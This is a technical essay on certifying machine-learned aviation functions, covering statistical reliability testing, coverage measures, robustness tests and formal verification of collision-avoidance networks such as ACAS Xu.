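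Bayesian methods start from a degree of belief in each possible failure rate and update it with the test results. But the starting belief can determine the answer when the tests contain few or no failures. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) reduce this problem with conservative Bayesian inference in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is at most ε". The method then searches all starting beliefs that fit this statement and uses the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim.

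For a claim that the rate is at most p, with a starting confidence θ in the stricter rate ε, the least confidence after n hours without failure is approximately

c = θ · e^(−εn) / ( θ · e^(−εn) + (1 − θ) · e^(−pn) )

Zhao and colleagues apply this to the claim that self-driving cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. The classical calculation requires 275 million miles without a death. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million, but one who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million.

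The same formula gives these figures for runway guidance with a target of 10⁻⁵ per hour:

| Starting confidence that the rate is at most 10⁻⁷ | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence in 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|
| 10% | 519,000 |
| 50% | 297,000 |
| 90% | 75,000 |
| 95% | none |

An even chance that the guidance is 100 times better than it needs to be leads to almost the same number of test hours as the classical calculation. Only a strong belief reduces the hours substantially, and it is hard to see what would justify one for a learned function. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety subsystems without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional means. They say that justifying strong enough beliefs for self-driving cars is still an unsolved problem. For a target of 10⁻⁹, even 90% confidence in a rate of 10⁻¹¹ would leave about 86,000 years of testing.

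A single failure also adds much more testing under this method. Suppose the assessor who has 90% confidence thinks that no such system could fail less often than 10⁻⁹ per hour. After one failure, the total testing required rises from 75,000 hours to about a million, more than twice the classical figure. It rises this much because, under the least favourable starting belief, a good system is almost perfect. Such a system would hardly ever have produced the failure, so the failure suggests that the system is bad.

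The result can also depend on how much detail the failure records contain. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, analyse a safety monitor that can either raise a false alarm or miss a danger. If the records identify the type of failure, and the assessor has set a lower limit only on the total failure rate, one failure reduces the conservative confidence to zero and no amount of further testing restores it. If the records give only the number of failures, a finite number of further tests can restore the same assessor's confidence. Salako and Muhammad call this more favourable result from coarser records dangerously optimistic. Confidence does not fall to zero if the assessor can justify a lower limit for each type of failure. For the runway detector, this is a good reason to record missed runways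 and misplaced corners separately.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, find that when test results may be correlated, an assessor who starts with too little confidence will eventually lose more of it as failure-free tests accumulate. In some scenarios, a series of tests with no failures supports less confidence than a series with a few. A plausible explanation is that a long run of successes can also suggest that results come in runs, in which case a run of failures may still be ahead.

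### Fleets and simulators

A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, accumulates 300,000 hours in one year. The detector could run on them without showing its output to the crew, so its errors would do no harm. But showing a failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per flight hour would take 1,000 such aircraft ten years, and showing one below 10⁻⁹ would take them 1,000 years.

Fleet hours are also weaker evidence than they appear. Every aircraft carries the same frozen model, so an image that makes one copy fail will make every copy fail. If the fleet serves 20 airports, its 300,000 hours are good evidence about those airports but weak evidence about a new one. Detecting failures also requires comparing the reported corners with an independent record of the aircraft's position on every approach.

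Simulation removes the limit on test hours. Butler and Finelli observed that testing can demonstrate very low failure rates if a system receives inputs rarely and each test is fast. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, they calculated that testing for the ten-hour mission above would take 16 days. They dismissed this approach for flight control, which takes ten or more inputs a second. A landing aid falls between these cases because it processes many frames during an approach but handles only one approach per flight. If flights last two hours, demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour requires 1.5 billion approaches, or 900 billion frames at 600 per approach. A hundred computers, each generating and processing 1,000 frames a second, would finish in less than four months.

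Computing power is therefore no longer the main obstacle. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that cheap computers had made extensive simulated testing feasible, but that doubts about the test equipment and about how testers know the right answer then limit confidence in the results. For a runway detector, the main doubt is whether the images are realistic enough. Suppose there is a 10% chance that real scenes contain something missing from the simulator that makes the detector exceed its target failure rate. Simulation alone then cannot support more than 90% confidence that the detector meets the target, however many approaches it includes.

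### A second channel

The remaining reply is to ask less of the model. When Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993, guidelines for the UK nuclear industry assumed that safety-critical software could never do better than one failure in 10,000 demands, which led designers to add separate safeguards. A designer could similarly pair the runway detector with a second channel that checks its answer. The guidance then misleads the crew only if both fail:

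P(both fail) = P(detector fails) · P(check fails, given that the detector has failed)

Suppose the limit is 2 × 10⁻⁵ per approach and the detector is wrong on one approach in 1,000. The check can then miss at most 2% of the detector's wrong answers. Showing this takes about 150 wrong answers, all of them caught. Collecting that many takes about 150,000 approaches, the same number needed to test the whole system directly.

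The developer can reduce testing only by assuming that the channels fail independently, in which case any 150 approaches would be enough to test the check. Butler and Finelli show how much this assumption can matter, using an example of three programs that each run once a second, fail once in a million runs, and vote on the answer. The system fails about once in 100 million hours if the programs fail independently, but its failure probability could be as high as one in 100 per hour if they don't.

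Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reports a 1980s test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs from one specification, which described how to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program passed 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million random cases. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. Two or more programs failed in 1,255 of the cases. If failures had been independent, the individual failure rates would have led to about 127 such cases.

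Some of the shared failures came from shared misunderstandings. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is false when the computer rounds the results. Knight and Leveson caution that their result covers one small problem and does not show that multiple versions are useless. Butler and Finelli report that other experiments confirmed the result.

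Littlewood and Strigini point out that even programs built without a shared misunderstanding will fail together more often than if their failures were independent, provided some inputs are harder than others. Suppose a tenth of approaches have a low sun, and two runway detectors each fail on 10% of those and 0.1% of the rest. Each fails on about 1.1% of approaches overall, so if their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.012%. Even if their failures are independent in any given lighting, both fail on 0.1%, more than eight times as many.

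Neural networks also tend to make errors on the same inputs. In the retraining experiments by Summers and Dinneen, pairs of networks that were each about 90% accurate disagreed on 10.7% of images. If both networks are wrong on a share b of the images, exactly one is wrong on 2 · (10% − b). They disagree on all of those images, so b must be at least about 4.6%, whereas independent errors would give 1%. When one network was wrong, the other was therefore also wrong at least about 46% of the time. These networks differed only in chance details of their training. Networks with different designs and data may share fewer errors, but two detectors trained on the same labels will both learn any error the annotators made in marking the runway threshold.

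A second neural network using the same camera is therefore a poor check. A satellite position combined with a runway database is better, because low sun and haze do not affect it. But if the developer calculated the training labels from the same database, a misplaced runway threshold in it would lead both channels to the same wrong answer. EASA's refusal to let developers lower the assurance level of an item inside a learned component is therefore reasonable, since such a reduction normally relies on independence.

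Redundancy is more convincing when the aircraft can safely do without the function. Knight and Leveson describe the slat and flap control of the Airbus A310, which compares the outputs of two programs and disconnects if they differ by too much. It can do this because backup procedures allow a safe landing. Runway guidance could disconnect in the same way. But the comparison helps only when the outputs differ, so the developer still has to know how often both are wrong in the same way.

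### The cap at DAL C

The draft industry standard, ARP6983 / ED-324, can be used only for functions up to DAL C, for which the usual target is 10⁻⁵ failures per flight hour. Testing seems to reach its limit at about the same level. Before approval, a fleet could collect the 300,000 hours needed for that target, but not the 30 million needed for the next one.

In their 2025 presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE give a different reason for the cap, saying that it "guards against novelty uncertainties". They describe the standard as incremental and cautious. EASA similarly attributes its own limit to little experience and unsettled methods. The arithmetic alone could not justify the cap, because it would also exclude conventional software from DAL A and B.

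As machine-learned functions accumulate service and become less novel, the committee could reasonably raise the cap to admit more critical ones. But demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour will still take the same number of test hours. A runway detector at DAL B would therefore need support from something other than failure-free testing, such as a second channel of a different kind or a mathematical proof about the model.

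## Testing across conditions and under disturbance

A count of failure-free hours shows how long a function has worked, but not under which conditions. A thousand approaches at noon in clear air add to the count without showing how the function performs in low sun. Testers therefore also need a rule for which conditions and disturbances to include, and for when they have included enough.

For conventional software, testing ends when every requirement has passing tests and those tests have run as much of the code as the software level demands. The requirements condition also applies to a learned function. Objective LM-10 in Issue 02 calls for requirements-based tests of the trained model and an analysis confirming that the tests cover every requirement. Code coverage is not a useful measure for a neural network, because a single image runs every line of its program. EASA uses coverage of the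 ODD instead. Under LM-16, the developer confirms that the performance evaluation covered all pairs of ODD parameters and that the stability tests covered the whole ODD. Researchers have tried another substitute for code coverage, measuring how much of the network's internal behaviour the tests trigger.

### Neuron coverage

A neuron is one output of a network layer, that is, one entry in the result of max(0, Wa + b). *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, which is the share of neurons that at least one test pushes above a chosen threshold t:

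NC = (neurons with an output above t in at least one test) / (all neurons)

The reasoning is that each neuron acts somewhat like a learned rule, so a neuron that never becomes active is a rule that nobody has tested. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) likens the measure to statement coverage. Later measures set finer or stranger targets:

| Measure | What the tests have to reach |
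|---|---|
| k-multisection coverage | each of k equal sections of the range that a neuron's output had in training |
| Neuron boundary coverage | outputs below or above that range |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | outputs above that range |
| Top-k neuron coverage | each neuron being among the k most active in its layer |
| Surprise coverage | each of several bands of distance between a test's neuron outputs and those of the training data |

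If a runway detector's neuron gave outputs from 0 to 10 in training and k is 5, the tests need to produce outputs in each of the ranges 0–2, 2–4, 4–6, 6–8 and 8–10. An output of 12 would count towards boundary coverage instead.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, set out three properties a neuron coverage measure needs before testers can use it to decide when to stop. Adding a test must never lower the score, the order of the tests must not affect it, and it must have a known maximum. They show that a leading recent measure, which uses the variance of neuron outputs, has none of these properties. For example, if a neuron's outputs in two tests are 10 and −10, their variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, even though the larger set still includes the first two tests. The measure's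 inventors proposed updating the score only when it rises, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. In 20 random orders of the same images, the lowest score was up to 10.4% below the highest.

The maximum score on the older measures is a poor stopping point. *DeepXplore* reached 100% neuron coverage of three self-driving networks, excluding their fully connected layers, in about ten seconds by altering 12 road images. Boundary coverage is harder to raise. In *DeepHunter* (2018), a search for new test images raised it from 0.04% to 3.1% on one network. Nobody knows how much of the remaining 97% realistic images could reach, so a tester cannot tell whether 3.1% is good.

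### Whether neuron coverage finds faults

Coverage that is easy to achieve could still be useful if tests with higher coverage found more faults. Early results were encouraging. *DeepXplore*'s search covered about 34 percentage points more neurons than the same number of random test images, and it found thousands of wrong answers in 15 networks. But the search looked for images that both covered new neurons and made several networks disagree, and the disagreements alone might have led it to most of the errors. In *NPC* (2022), neuron coverage and k-multisection coverage rose as test sets contained more naturally occurring errors, but not always when the errors came from adversarial images, which are altered slightly to fool the network.

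Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, found no correlation between coverage and faults in natural images, using five networks and four data sets. They grouped similar errors and counted each group as one fault, because a network that misreads 50 similar images probably does so for one reason. This difference in counting may explain part of the disagreement with *NPC*. Counting groups is also better for a developer, who would rather find a new kind of failure than another example of a known one.

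More recent work has not made a stronger case for neuron coverage. Kim and colleagues cite experiments in which raising it made the test images less natural and sometimes coincided with finding fewer faults. They also argue that coverage differs from fault-finding, since a test set made only of unusual cases may expose many faults while covering little. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers and still lists the link between coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) extends the research to language models. For an aircraft function, a neuron coverage score seems to add little to the evidence, and EASA's list for LM-16 does not include one.

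Aghababaeyan and colleagues had more success with a measure of how varied the images are. A separate, general-purpose image network describes each image by a list of numbers, which form one row of a table V. The diversity of the set is then

G = det(V · Vᵀ)

which is the squared volume that the rows span. For two images whose rows have length 1 and lie at an angle θ, G is sin²θ. It is 1 if the rows are at right angles, 0.25 at 30 degrees and 0 if the images are identical. Sets with a higher G contained more faults, and calculating G requires neither labels nor running the network under test. A runway team could use it to choose which of a million unlabelled frames to label next. It has no natural maximum, so it does not say when to stop. It would also respond mostly to the scenery, because a distant runway fills so few pixels.

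### Pairs of operating conditions

Coverage of the ODD has a clearer meaning, because the targets are conditions that an engineer can name. Ten parameters divided into five bands each give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations, far too many to fly. Tests can instead cover every pair of values. There are 45 ways to choose two parameters and 25 combinations of bands for each, which makes 1,125 pairs. Each test contains 45 pairs, so covering them all takes at least 25 tests, and test-planning software typically needs a few dozen. The example ODD for the runway detector has 230,400 cells but only 683 pairs of values, before the impossible pairs are removed.

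EASA's wording does not specify how finely to divide each parameter or how many images each pair of values needs. One image per pair would be enough for conventional code that treats every input in a group alike, but it shows almost nothing about a detector that misses 1% of frames at random places in each group. By the arithmetic of the previous section, showing a miss rate below 1% for one pair of values takes about 300 independent images without a miss. Each image counts towards 45 pairs, so an evenly spread set of 7,500 images could in principle provide 300 for every pair. Even then, if the true miss rate were 0.1% everywhere, about a quarter of the pairs would show at least one miss. To avoid arguments about each miss, the developer has to decide beforehand how many to allow.

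### Failures that take three conditions

Suppose the runway detector copes with a low sun, a wet runway and a dirty lens, and with any two of them, but fails when all three occur together. The glare from the wet surface spreads across the dirt on the lens and hides the runway's edges. Four tests cover every pair of values and miss the failure:

| Test | Sun | Runway | Lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high | dry | clean |
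| 2 | low | wet | clean |
| 3 | low | dry | dirty |
| 4 | high | wet | dirty |

Covering all triples avoids this but requires more tests. Ten parameters with five bands each have 15,000 triples of values, and one test covers 120 of them, so at least 125 tests are needed. A pairwise set of 50 tests covers at most 6,000 triples, or 40%.

Whether testing pairs of conditions is enough depends on how many conditions real failures involve. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo examined failure reports for conventional software in 2004 and found that one or two conditions were enough to trigger about 97% of the failures in medical devices, but only 76% in a web browser. None of the failures they examined required more than six.

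These figures are probably too optimistic for a learned function. A conventional program fails under a combination of conditions when some branch tests for that combination, and programmers rarely write branches that test six conditions. A neural network mixes all its inputs in every calculation, and the errors from different conditions can add up. Suppose a low sun adds 0.8 pixels to the corner error, and a wet runway and a dirty lens add 0.7 each. Any two together add at most 1.5 pixels, which is within a limit of two, but all three add 2.2. If ten conditions each added 0.25 pixels, the detector would fail only when at least nine of them occurred together, and no practical set of test combinations would be sure to include such a case.

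In the same example, an easy remedy is to record the size of the error in each test as well as whether the test passed. A tester who sees errors of 0.7, 0.8 and 1.5 pixels can tell that they are nearing the limit and test the three conditions together. The tests still cover only the listed parameters, and the example ODD does not list dirt on the lens.

### Filling every combination for a collision-avoidance system

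With few parameters, a developer can aim for every combination. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, tried this on VerticalCAS, which tells pilots whether to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. It has five inputs:

| Input | Bands |
|---|---|
| Difference in altitude, up to 1,500 feet either way | 100 |
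| Own vertical speed, up to 3,200 feet per minute either way | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | 32 |
| Time to closest approach, up to 60 seconds | 60 |
| Previous advice | 9 |

That makes 55,296,000 combinations. The researchers held the other aircraft in level flight and ignored the previous advice, which left 192,000. They then removed combinations that cannot lead to a near collision (a separation of less than 100 feet). Ten seconds before the closest approach, for example, an aircraft can climb or descend at most another 533 feet, so only altitude differences up to 633 feet can lead to a near collision. They also removed encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically. This left 76,416 combinations.

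The test data consisted of 1.97 million states from earlier simulations, but these covered only 2,001 of the remaining combinations, or 2.6%. Those simulations were not designed for coverage, so the low figure is not a criticism of them. It does show that a large number of tests can still lack variety. The list of 74,415 missing combinations is useful because software can turn it into new scenarios.

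The reduction seems to remove some combinations that matter for safety, although Stefani and colleagues say it keeps them all. For example, it removes encounters in which an aircraft is below the other one and descending. That aircraft is safe only as long as it keeps descending. A faulty network might advise the pilot to climb, and the tests should look for this failure. Ignoring the previous advice also merges nine inputs to which the network may respond differently.

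The researchers call full coverage necessary but not sufficient, because a combination counts as covered once a single test falls in it, whether or not the network's advice was right. Their method also requires parameters that can be put on a scale, so for a runway detector it could handle the sun's elevation but not the surroundings.

### Stability and robustness tests

Within the conditions they have chosen, testers also disturb the input. Objective LM-12 covers the trained model's stability against small fluctuations such as sensor noise, and LM-13 covers its robustness in adverse conditions. Between them they call for four kinds of test, which for the runway detector could look like this:

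| Disturbance | How testers make the cases | Expected answer | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | add noise measured on the real camera to test images | the output for the undisturbed image, within a tolerance | noise of this size moves the corners acceptably little |
| Edge and corner cases | fly or simulate the limits of the ODD, singly and together | the labelled corners | the detector is accurate enough at the limits tested |
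| Inputs outside the ODD | collect images of night, snow or no runway at all | withdrawn guidance, or "no runway in view" | the system recognises these kinds of unsuitable image |
| Adversarial inputs | search for a tiny change that causes a large error | the output for the unchanged image | this search found no harmful change |

Engineers can measure a camera's noise by filming a fixed scene and recording how much each pixel varies. They should do this in both dim and bright light, because the noise changes with the light. The acceptable level of noise has to be based on the aircraft's needs. EASA is right to want these tests throughout the operational design domain (ODD), because noise that is harmless at 500 m may hide a runway that is only six pixels wide in the image.

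Noise tests check only whether the outputs are stable, so the tester also has to compare the outputs with the labels to check accuracy. A detector that places a corner ten pixels off passes every noise test if its output stays the same when noise is added. The test plan must identify singular points in advance, such as a runway just entering the picture, and specify which outputs are acceptable there.

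**Edge and corner cases.** Six of the runway detector's eight ODD parameters are numeric, and combining their lowest and highest values gives 64 corners. Dependencies between parameters rule some of these out. For example, a runway 18 m wide at 5,000 m is outside the ODD, so the tester moves that corner in to 2,520 m. EASA gives snow and fog as examples of edge cases for functions whose ODD includes them.

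For the landing-gear warning, 499 and 501 feet were good tests because the code changes its behaviour at 500. A neural network has no line of code that changes its behaviour at a sun elevation of 5°, so its worst errors may occur anywhere in the range of conditions. Tests at the limits are worthwhile because conditions there are physically hardest, but they cannot replace tests in the middle of the range. For example, the detector that relied on approach lights would have failed on a clear day at a distance well within the limits.

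The MLEAP Consortium suggests looking for difficult cases at several levels, from single pixels up to whole scenarios. For the runway detector, the levels might include:

- pixel: noise, or a dead column on the sensor
- domain: a new camera, or haze over the whole image
- object: a cross painted on a closed runway
- scene: a taxiway parallel to the runway
- scenario: runway lights that go out halfway through the approach

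**Inputs outside the ODD.** The system should usually withdraw its guidance for these inputs, so the test mainly checks the monitor. A monitor that rejected every image would pass, so the developer also needs to measure the share of good images inside the ODD that it rejects. The larger difficulty is that the conditions outside the ODD cannot all be listed, and a monitor that passes tests on night and snow images may still accept images with smoke.

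Brat, in *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, describes a NASA approach that gives some idea of how far inputs can differ from the training data before performance drops. The team built a series of test sets, each less like the training data than the last, and measured performance on each. For the runway detector, the series might go from new flights at known airports to new airports nearby, then to another continent, then to another camera. If the miss rates were 1%, 1.5%, 2% and 12%, the developer would know to limit the approval to the original camera. However, people decide the order of the sets, and a change that looks small to them may greatly affect the network.

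**Adversarial inputs.** EASA defines these broadly, as cases that do not come from the requirements but may still affect the expected behaviour. The best-known kind uses the mathematics of training in reverse. The search calculates how the loss changes with each pixel, instead of each weight, and moves the pixels to raise it:

x′ = x + η · sign(∂ℓ/∂x)

where η is the largest change allowed to any pixel. This does far more damage than random noise of the same size, because all the changes push the same way. In a simple sum over n pixels with weights of equal size, the effect of random changes grows with √n but that of coordinated ones grows with n. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, the coordinated change is 224 times as strong. Passing a noise test is therefore no evidence about adversarial inputs.

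It is less clear how much a failure matters. No weather changes every pixel in the most harmful direction, and an attacker would need access to the camera's data to do so. Aghababaeyan and colleagues call such inputs mostly unrealistic and warn against using them to judge accuracy on natural images. These inputs are more relevant to information security and to finding where the detector's answers are fragile. Passing the test is also weak evidence, since a longer or better search might find a failure. Only a mathematical proof can rule out failures for every change up to a given size.

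EASA suggests adding the adversarial images to the training data and retraining the model. The new model needs a new search for adversarial images, because the old ones no longer show where it is weak. EASA also asks for stability and robustness tests on the inference model (IMP-09 and IMP-10), but its suggestions for those tests leave out adversarial cases.

### Tests without a known answer

Most of these tests need labels, which are expensive. Metamorphic testing avoids them by checking a relation between two outputs. The tester may not know where the runway is in an image but does know that moving the image ten pixels to the right should move the reported corners by the same amount. The noise test above works this way.

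The relation has to suit the error. Suppose the detector always reports corners five pixels too far left in images 1,000 pixels wide:

| Relation | Corner at pixel 400 | Changed image | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the image 10 pixels right | reported at 395 | true position 410, reported at 405 | the output moved by 10, so the test passes |
| Mirror the image | reported at 395 | true position 600, reported at 595, which mirrors back to 405 | the two outputs differ by 10, so the test fails |

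Mirroring exposes the error because it reverses the direction of the offset. It also mirrors the painted runway numbers, so it would not be a fair test of a detector that has to read them.

Video provides further relations to test. If the aircraft's instruments show the nose swinging at 3° per second, the corners should move about 4.5 pixels between frames a tenth of a second apart. A developer could check this relation on thousands of unlabelled approaches and have people review only the frames that break it.

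Passing a metamorphic test shows only that the outputs are consistent with each other. A detector that reports "no runway" for every image satisfies all these relations, and so does one that has learned to mark the start of the pavement instead of the landing threshold. Metamorphic tests can greatly extend a labelled test set but cannot replace it.

*DeepXplore* also works without labels, by comparing several networks trained for the same task. If they disagree about an image, at least one is wrong. The method misses any mistake that all the networks share, which *DeepXplore* describes as unlikely for networks built independently. The shared errors in Summers and Dinneen's retraining experiments suggest that such mistakes may be more common, at least among networks of one design.

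### Searching for failures in simulation

A program can search for failures instead of relying on cases chosen in advance. In the usual loop, described by Guo and colleagues, the program starts from a pool of images, alters one, runs the network on it and keeps the altered image if it raises coverage. It repeats this until it reaches a target or runs out of time. Given the evidence on neuron coverage, it seems more sensible to keep images that bring the detector closer to failure, such as those that increase the corner error.

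A simulator allows the search to cover whole manoeuvres, which can reveal problems that tests on separate images miss. TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network, estimates from a camera image how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centreline and how far it is pointing off course. A controller steers by those estimates. Suppose two versions of TaxiNet each misjudge the distance by one metre. Tests on separate images would give both the same average size of error. But if one version's errors alternate between left and right, they largely cancel and the aircraft stays near the line. If the other always errs to the left, the controller settles a metre off the line.

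Fremont, Chiu and colleagues tested TaxiNet in this closed loop in 2020, using the X-Plane simulator. Their software varied conditions such as the time of day and the clouds, and searched for runs that broke the requirement to stay near the centreline. It found many, including some in which the aircraft left the runway. The researchers then looked for what the failures had in common, confirmed the causes with targeted tests, and retrained the network, which removed several kinds of failure. The diagnosis was arguably more useful than the list of failures, because the developers could use it to decide what data to add.

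NASA has also evaluated TaxiNet with noisy images, according to Brat, and uses a more selective search called adaptive stress testing. It looks for the most likely path to a failure. If dₜ is the disturbance at step t, such as a gust or a burst of glare, the program tries to find the sequence that maximises

Σₜ log p(dₜ), subject to the sequence ending in a failure

Suppose the runway guidance fails after five misses in a row. If five independent disturbances cause the misses, each with a probability of 0.05, their joint probability is about 3 × 10⁻⁷. One long burst of glare that causes all five misses, with a probability of 10⁻⁶, would be about three times as likely, so the search should report the glare. This keeps engineers from spending weeks on a less likely failure that needs a separate disturbance in every frame.

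The failure rate includes every path that leads to a failure, so it can be much higher than the probability of that one path. If 10,000 different bursts of glare each had a probability of 10⁻⁶ and each led to a failure, the guidance would fail about once in 100 approaches. The failures that a search collects also cannot be used directly to estimate the miss rate, because the program was designed to find failures. A search that finds nothing shows only that this program found no failure in this simulator. That result is stronger evidence if the same program quickly finds a weakness deliberately planted in a detector.

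## Proving properties of the trained function

A proof uses the network's arithmetic to show that a property holds for every input in a region, whereas a test checks only one input. The developer has to define the region with conditions on the inputs and the property with a condition on the outputs. For a runway detector, writing these conditions is the main difficulty.

### Bounds through a two-neuron network

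Let x be a change in an image's brightness, from −1 (darkest allowed) to 1 (brightest allowed), and let y be how far a reported runway corner then moves, in pixels. The requirement is that the corner moves by at most 1.5 pixels. A tiny network calculates y with two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x + 1)

h₂ = max(0, x)

y = h₁ − h₂ − 1

Interval bounds apply these steps to the whole range of x at once. Since x lies between −1 and 1, h₁ lies between 0 and 2, and h₂ between 0 and 1. The lower bound on y is therefore 0 − 1 − 1 = −2, and the upper bound is 2 − 0 − 1 = 1. No brightness change in the range can move the corner outside these bounds, but −2 breaks the requirement, so the result is inconclusive.

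The bounds are too wide because the calculation treats the neurons as unrelated. The output could reach −2 only if h₁ were 0 and h₂ were 1 at the same time, but h₁ is 0 only at x = −1 and h₂ is 1 only at x = 1.

Splitting the range at x = 0 helps. For darker images, h₁ lies between 0 and 1 and h₂ is 0, so y lies between −1 and 0. For brighter images, h₁ lies between 1 and 2 and h₂ between 0 and 1, so y lies between −1 and 1. Both ranges are within ±1.5 pixels, so these two calculations prove the requirement for all of the infinitely many values of x in the range.

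### Exact solvers and their cost

The bounds for brighter images are still wider than necessary. In that half, both neurons pass on their inputs unchanged, so y = (x + 1) − x − 1 = 0, and the corner doesn't move. Once the state of every neuron is known (zero, or passing on its input), the network is a linear formula, and standard methods can find its exact extremes. An exact solver works through the possible states, usually searching for an input in the region whose output breaks the property. If it finds one, the developer has a counterexample to study, and if it shows that none exists, the property is proved. The solver may also run out of time before it does either.

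A network with n neurons of this kind has up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, which for 300 neurons is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Solvers avoid checking most of them by computing quick bounds first. In the example, x + 1 is never negative, so only h₂ needs a split. A wider input region or a larger network leaves more neurons undecided, so the worst-case running time still grows exponentially.

### The ACAS Xu networks

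Much of the research on such proofs uses ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones that the MLEAP project also studied. When another aircraft (the intruder) is near, ACAS Xu advises either "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The original design looks up the advice in a table of scores. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), the table takes up over 2 GB, which is too much for older aircraft computers.

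Researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 neurons and takes five inputs: the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds. Together, the 45 networks take up 2.4 MB at four bytes per weight. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) reports that in simulation, networks of this kind perform about as well as the table.

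Engineers wrote ten properties for the networks. Property 3, for example, forbids "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. It defines that situation as a range of values for each of the five inputs, which a solver can use directly.

Reluplex, published in 2017, was the first solver of its type designed for neural networks. It proved many of the properties, but checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Solvers have since improved, as *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* shows (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The competition ran 186 checks, applying four of the properties to all 45 networks and another six to one network each. Three solvers settled all of them within the limit of 116 seconds per check, often in only a few seconds. They proved that the property held in 139 checks and found counterexamples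 in the other 47.

Those counterexamples matter because the networks had looked good in simulation. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) counts 36 of the 45 networks as unsafe because each breaks at least one property that applies to it.

A network that satisfied all ten properties could still allow a collision, because each property concerns a single piece of advice and avoiding an intruder takes a series of them. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) therefore includes the motion of the aircraft in the proof. It establishes safety for two simplified open-source systems, HorizontalCAS (HCAS), which advises turns, and VerticalCAS (VCAS), the system in the coverage study by Stefani and colleagues. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) applies the same kind of analysis to the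 early ACAS Xu networks and, as its title indicates, finds them unsafe.

### Safety Nets

A different approach is to accept that the network makes mistakes, find all of them and store the corrections. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, published in August, did this for HCAS and VCAS:

1. They trained networks to give the same advice as the original table.
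2. They ran the networks on every grid point, meaning every combination of input values in the table.
3. They stored each point where a network was wrong, with the right advice, in a small correction table.
4. In operation, the system rounds the measured inputs to the nearest grid point and looks there first. If the point is not in the correction table, the network answers.

The combined system agrees with the original table at every grid point, and a less accurate network only makes the correction table longer. The researchers used the same data for training, validation and testing. This would invalidate the results for a runway detector, but it is reasonable here because inputs are rounded before they reach the network, and the researchers have checked every possible rounded input.

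Networks with three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 neurons worked best among the sizes and designs the study compared. Training the networks only on the best advice at each point, instead of on the scores of all the options, also helped. For small VCAS networks, this reduced the share of points needing correction by at least a factor of ten. The last row of the table, which is not from the study, gives the size of a plain table with one byte of advice per grid point.

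| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the correction table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Plain table of advice | 2.05 MiB | 34.79 MiB |

Both systems would fit on a current flight management computer with 512 MB of memory. On a desktop processor they respond in under 50 millionths of a second on average, and they need to update the advice only about once a second.

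Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4 GiB or more that a table-based ACAS X needs, but ACAS X is a much larger system than HCAS or VCAS. For the two systems they built, the plain table would be smaller and just as correct. It needs no coordinates, because the position of each byte identifies its grid point. They estimate that storing their correction table more compactly would bring the VCAS total down to about 20 MiB. But the plain table for VCAS could also be halved, to about 17 MiB, because each piece of advice would fit in half a byte.

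Compression could matter more at full scale. The researchers estimate that ACAS Xu's full range of speeds and distances would produce about 1.2 billion grid points for each network, compared with 53,792 in HCAS. A plain table would take more than a gigabyte per network. They did not test whether networks would still get nearly all the points right at that scale, and they call their results a demonstration of the method, not a size estimate for a certified system.

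The guarantee also depends on the rounding. HCAS has a grid point every 9 degrees of bearing, so the system treats an intruder at 4 degrees as straight ahead, a sideways error of about 350 feet at a distance of 5,000 feet. The original tables interpolate between grid points instead. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) also rounds inputs so that it can check them all, and cites simulations in which rounding to the nearest point gave effective advice. An earlier Safety Net from 2021 avoided the problem by using solvers to prove agreement over whole boxes between grid values, but only for one time value and one pair of speeds.

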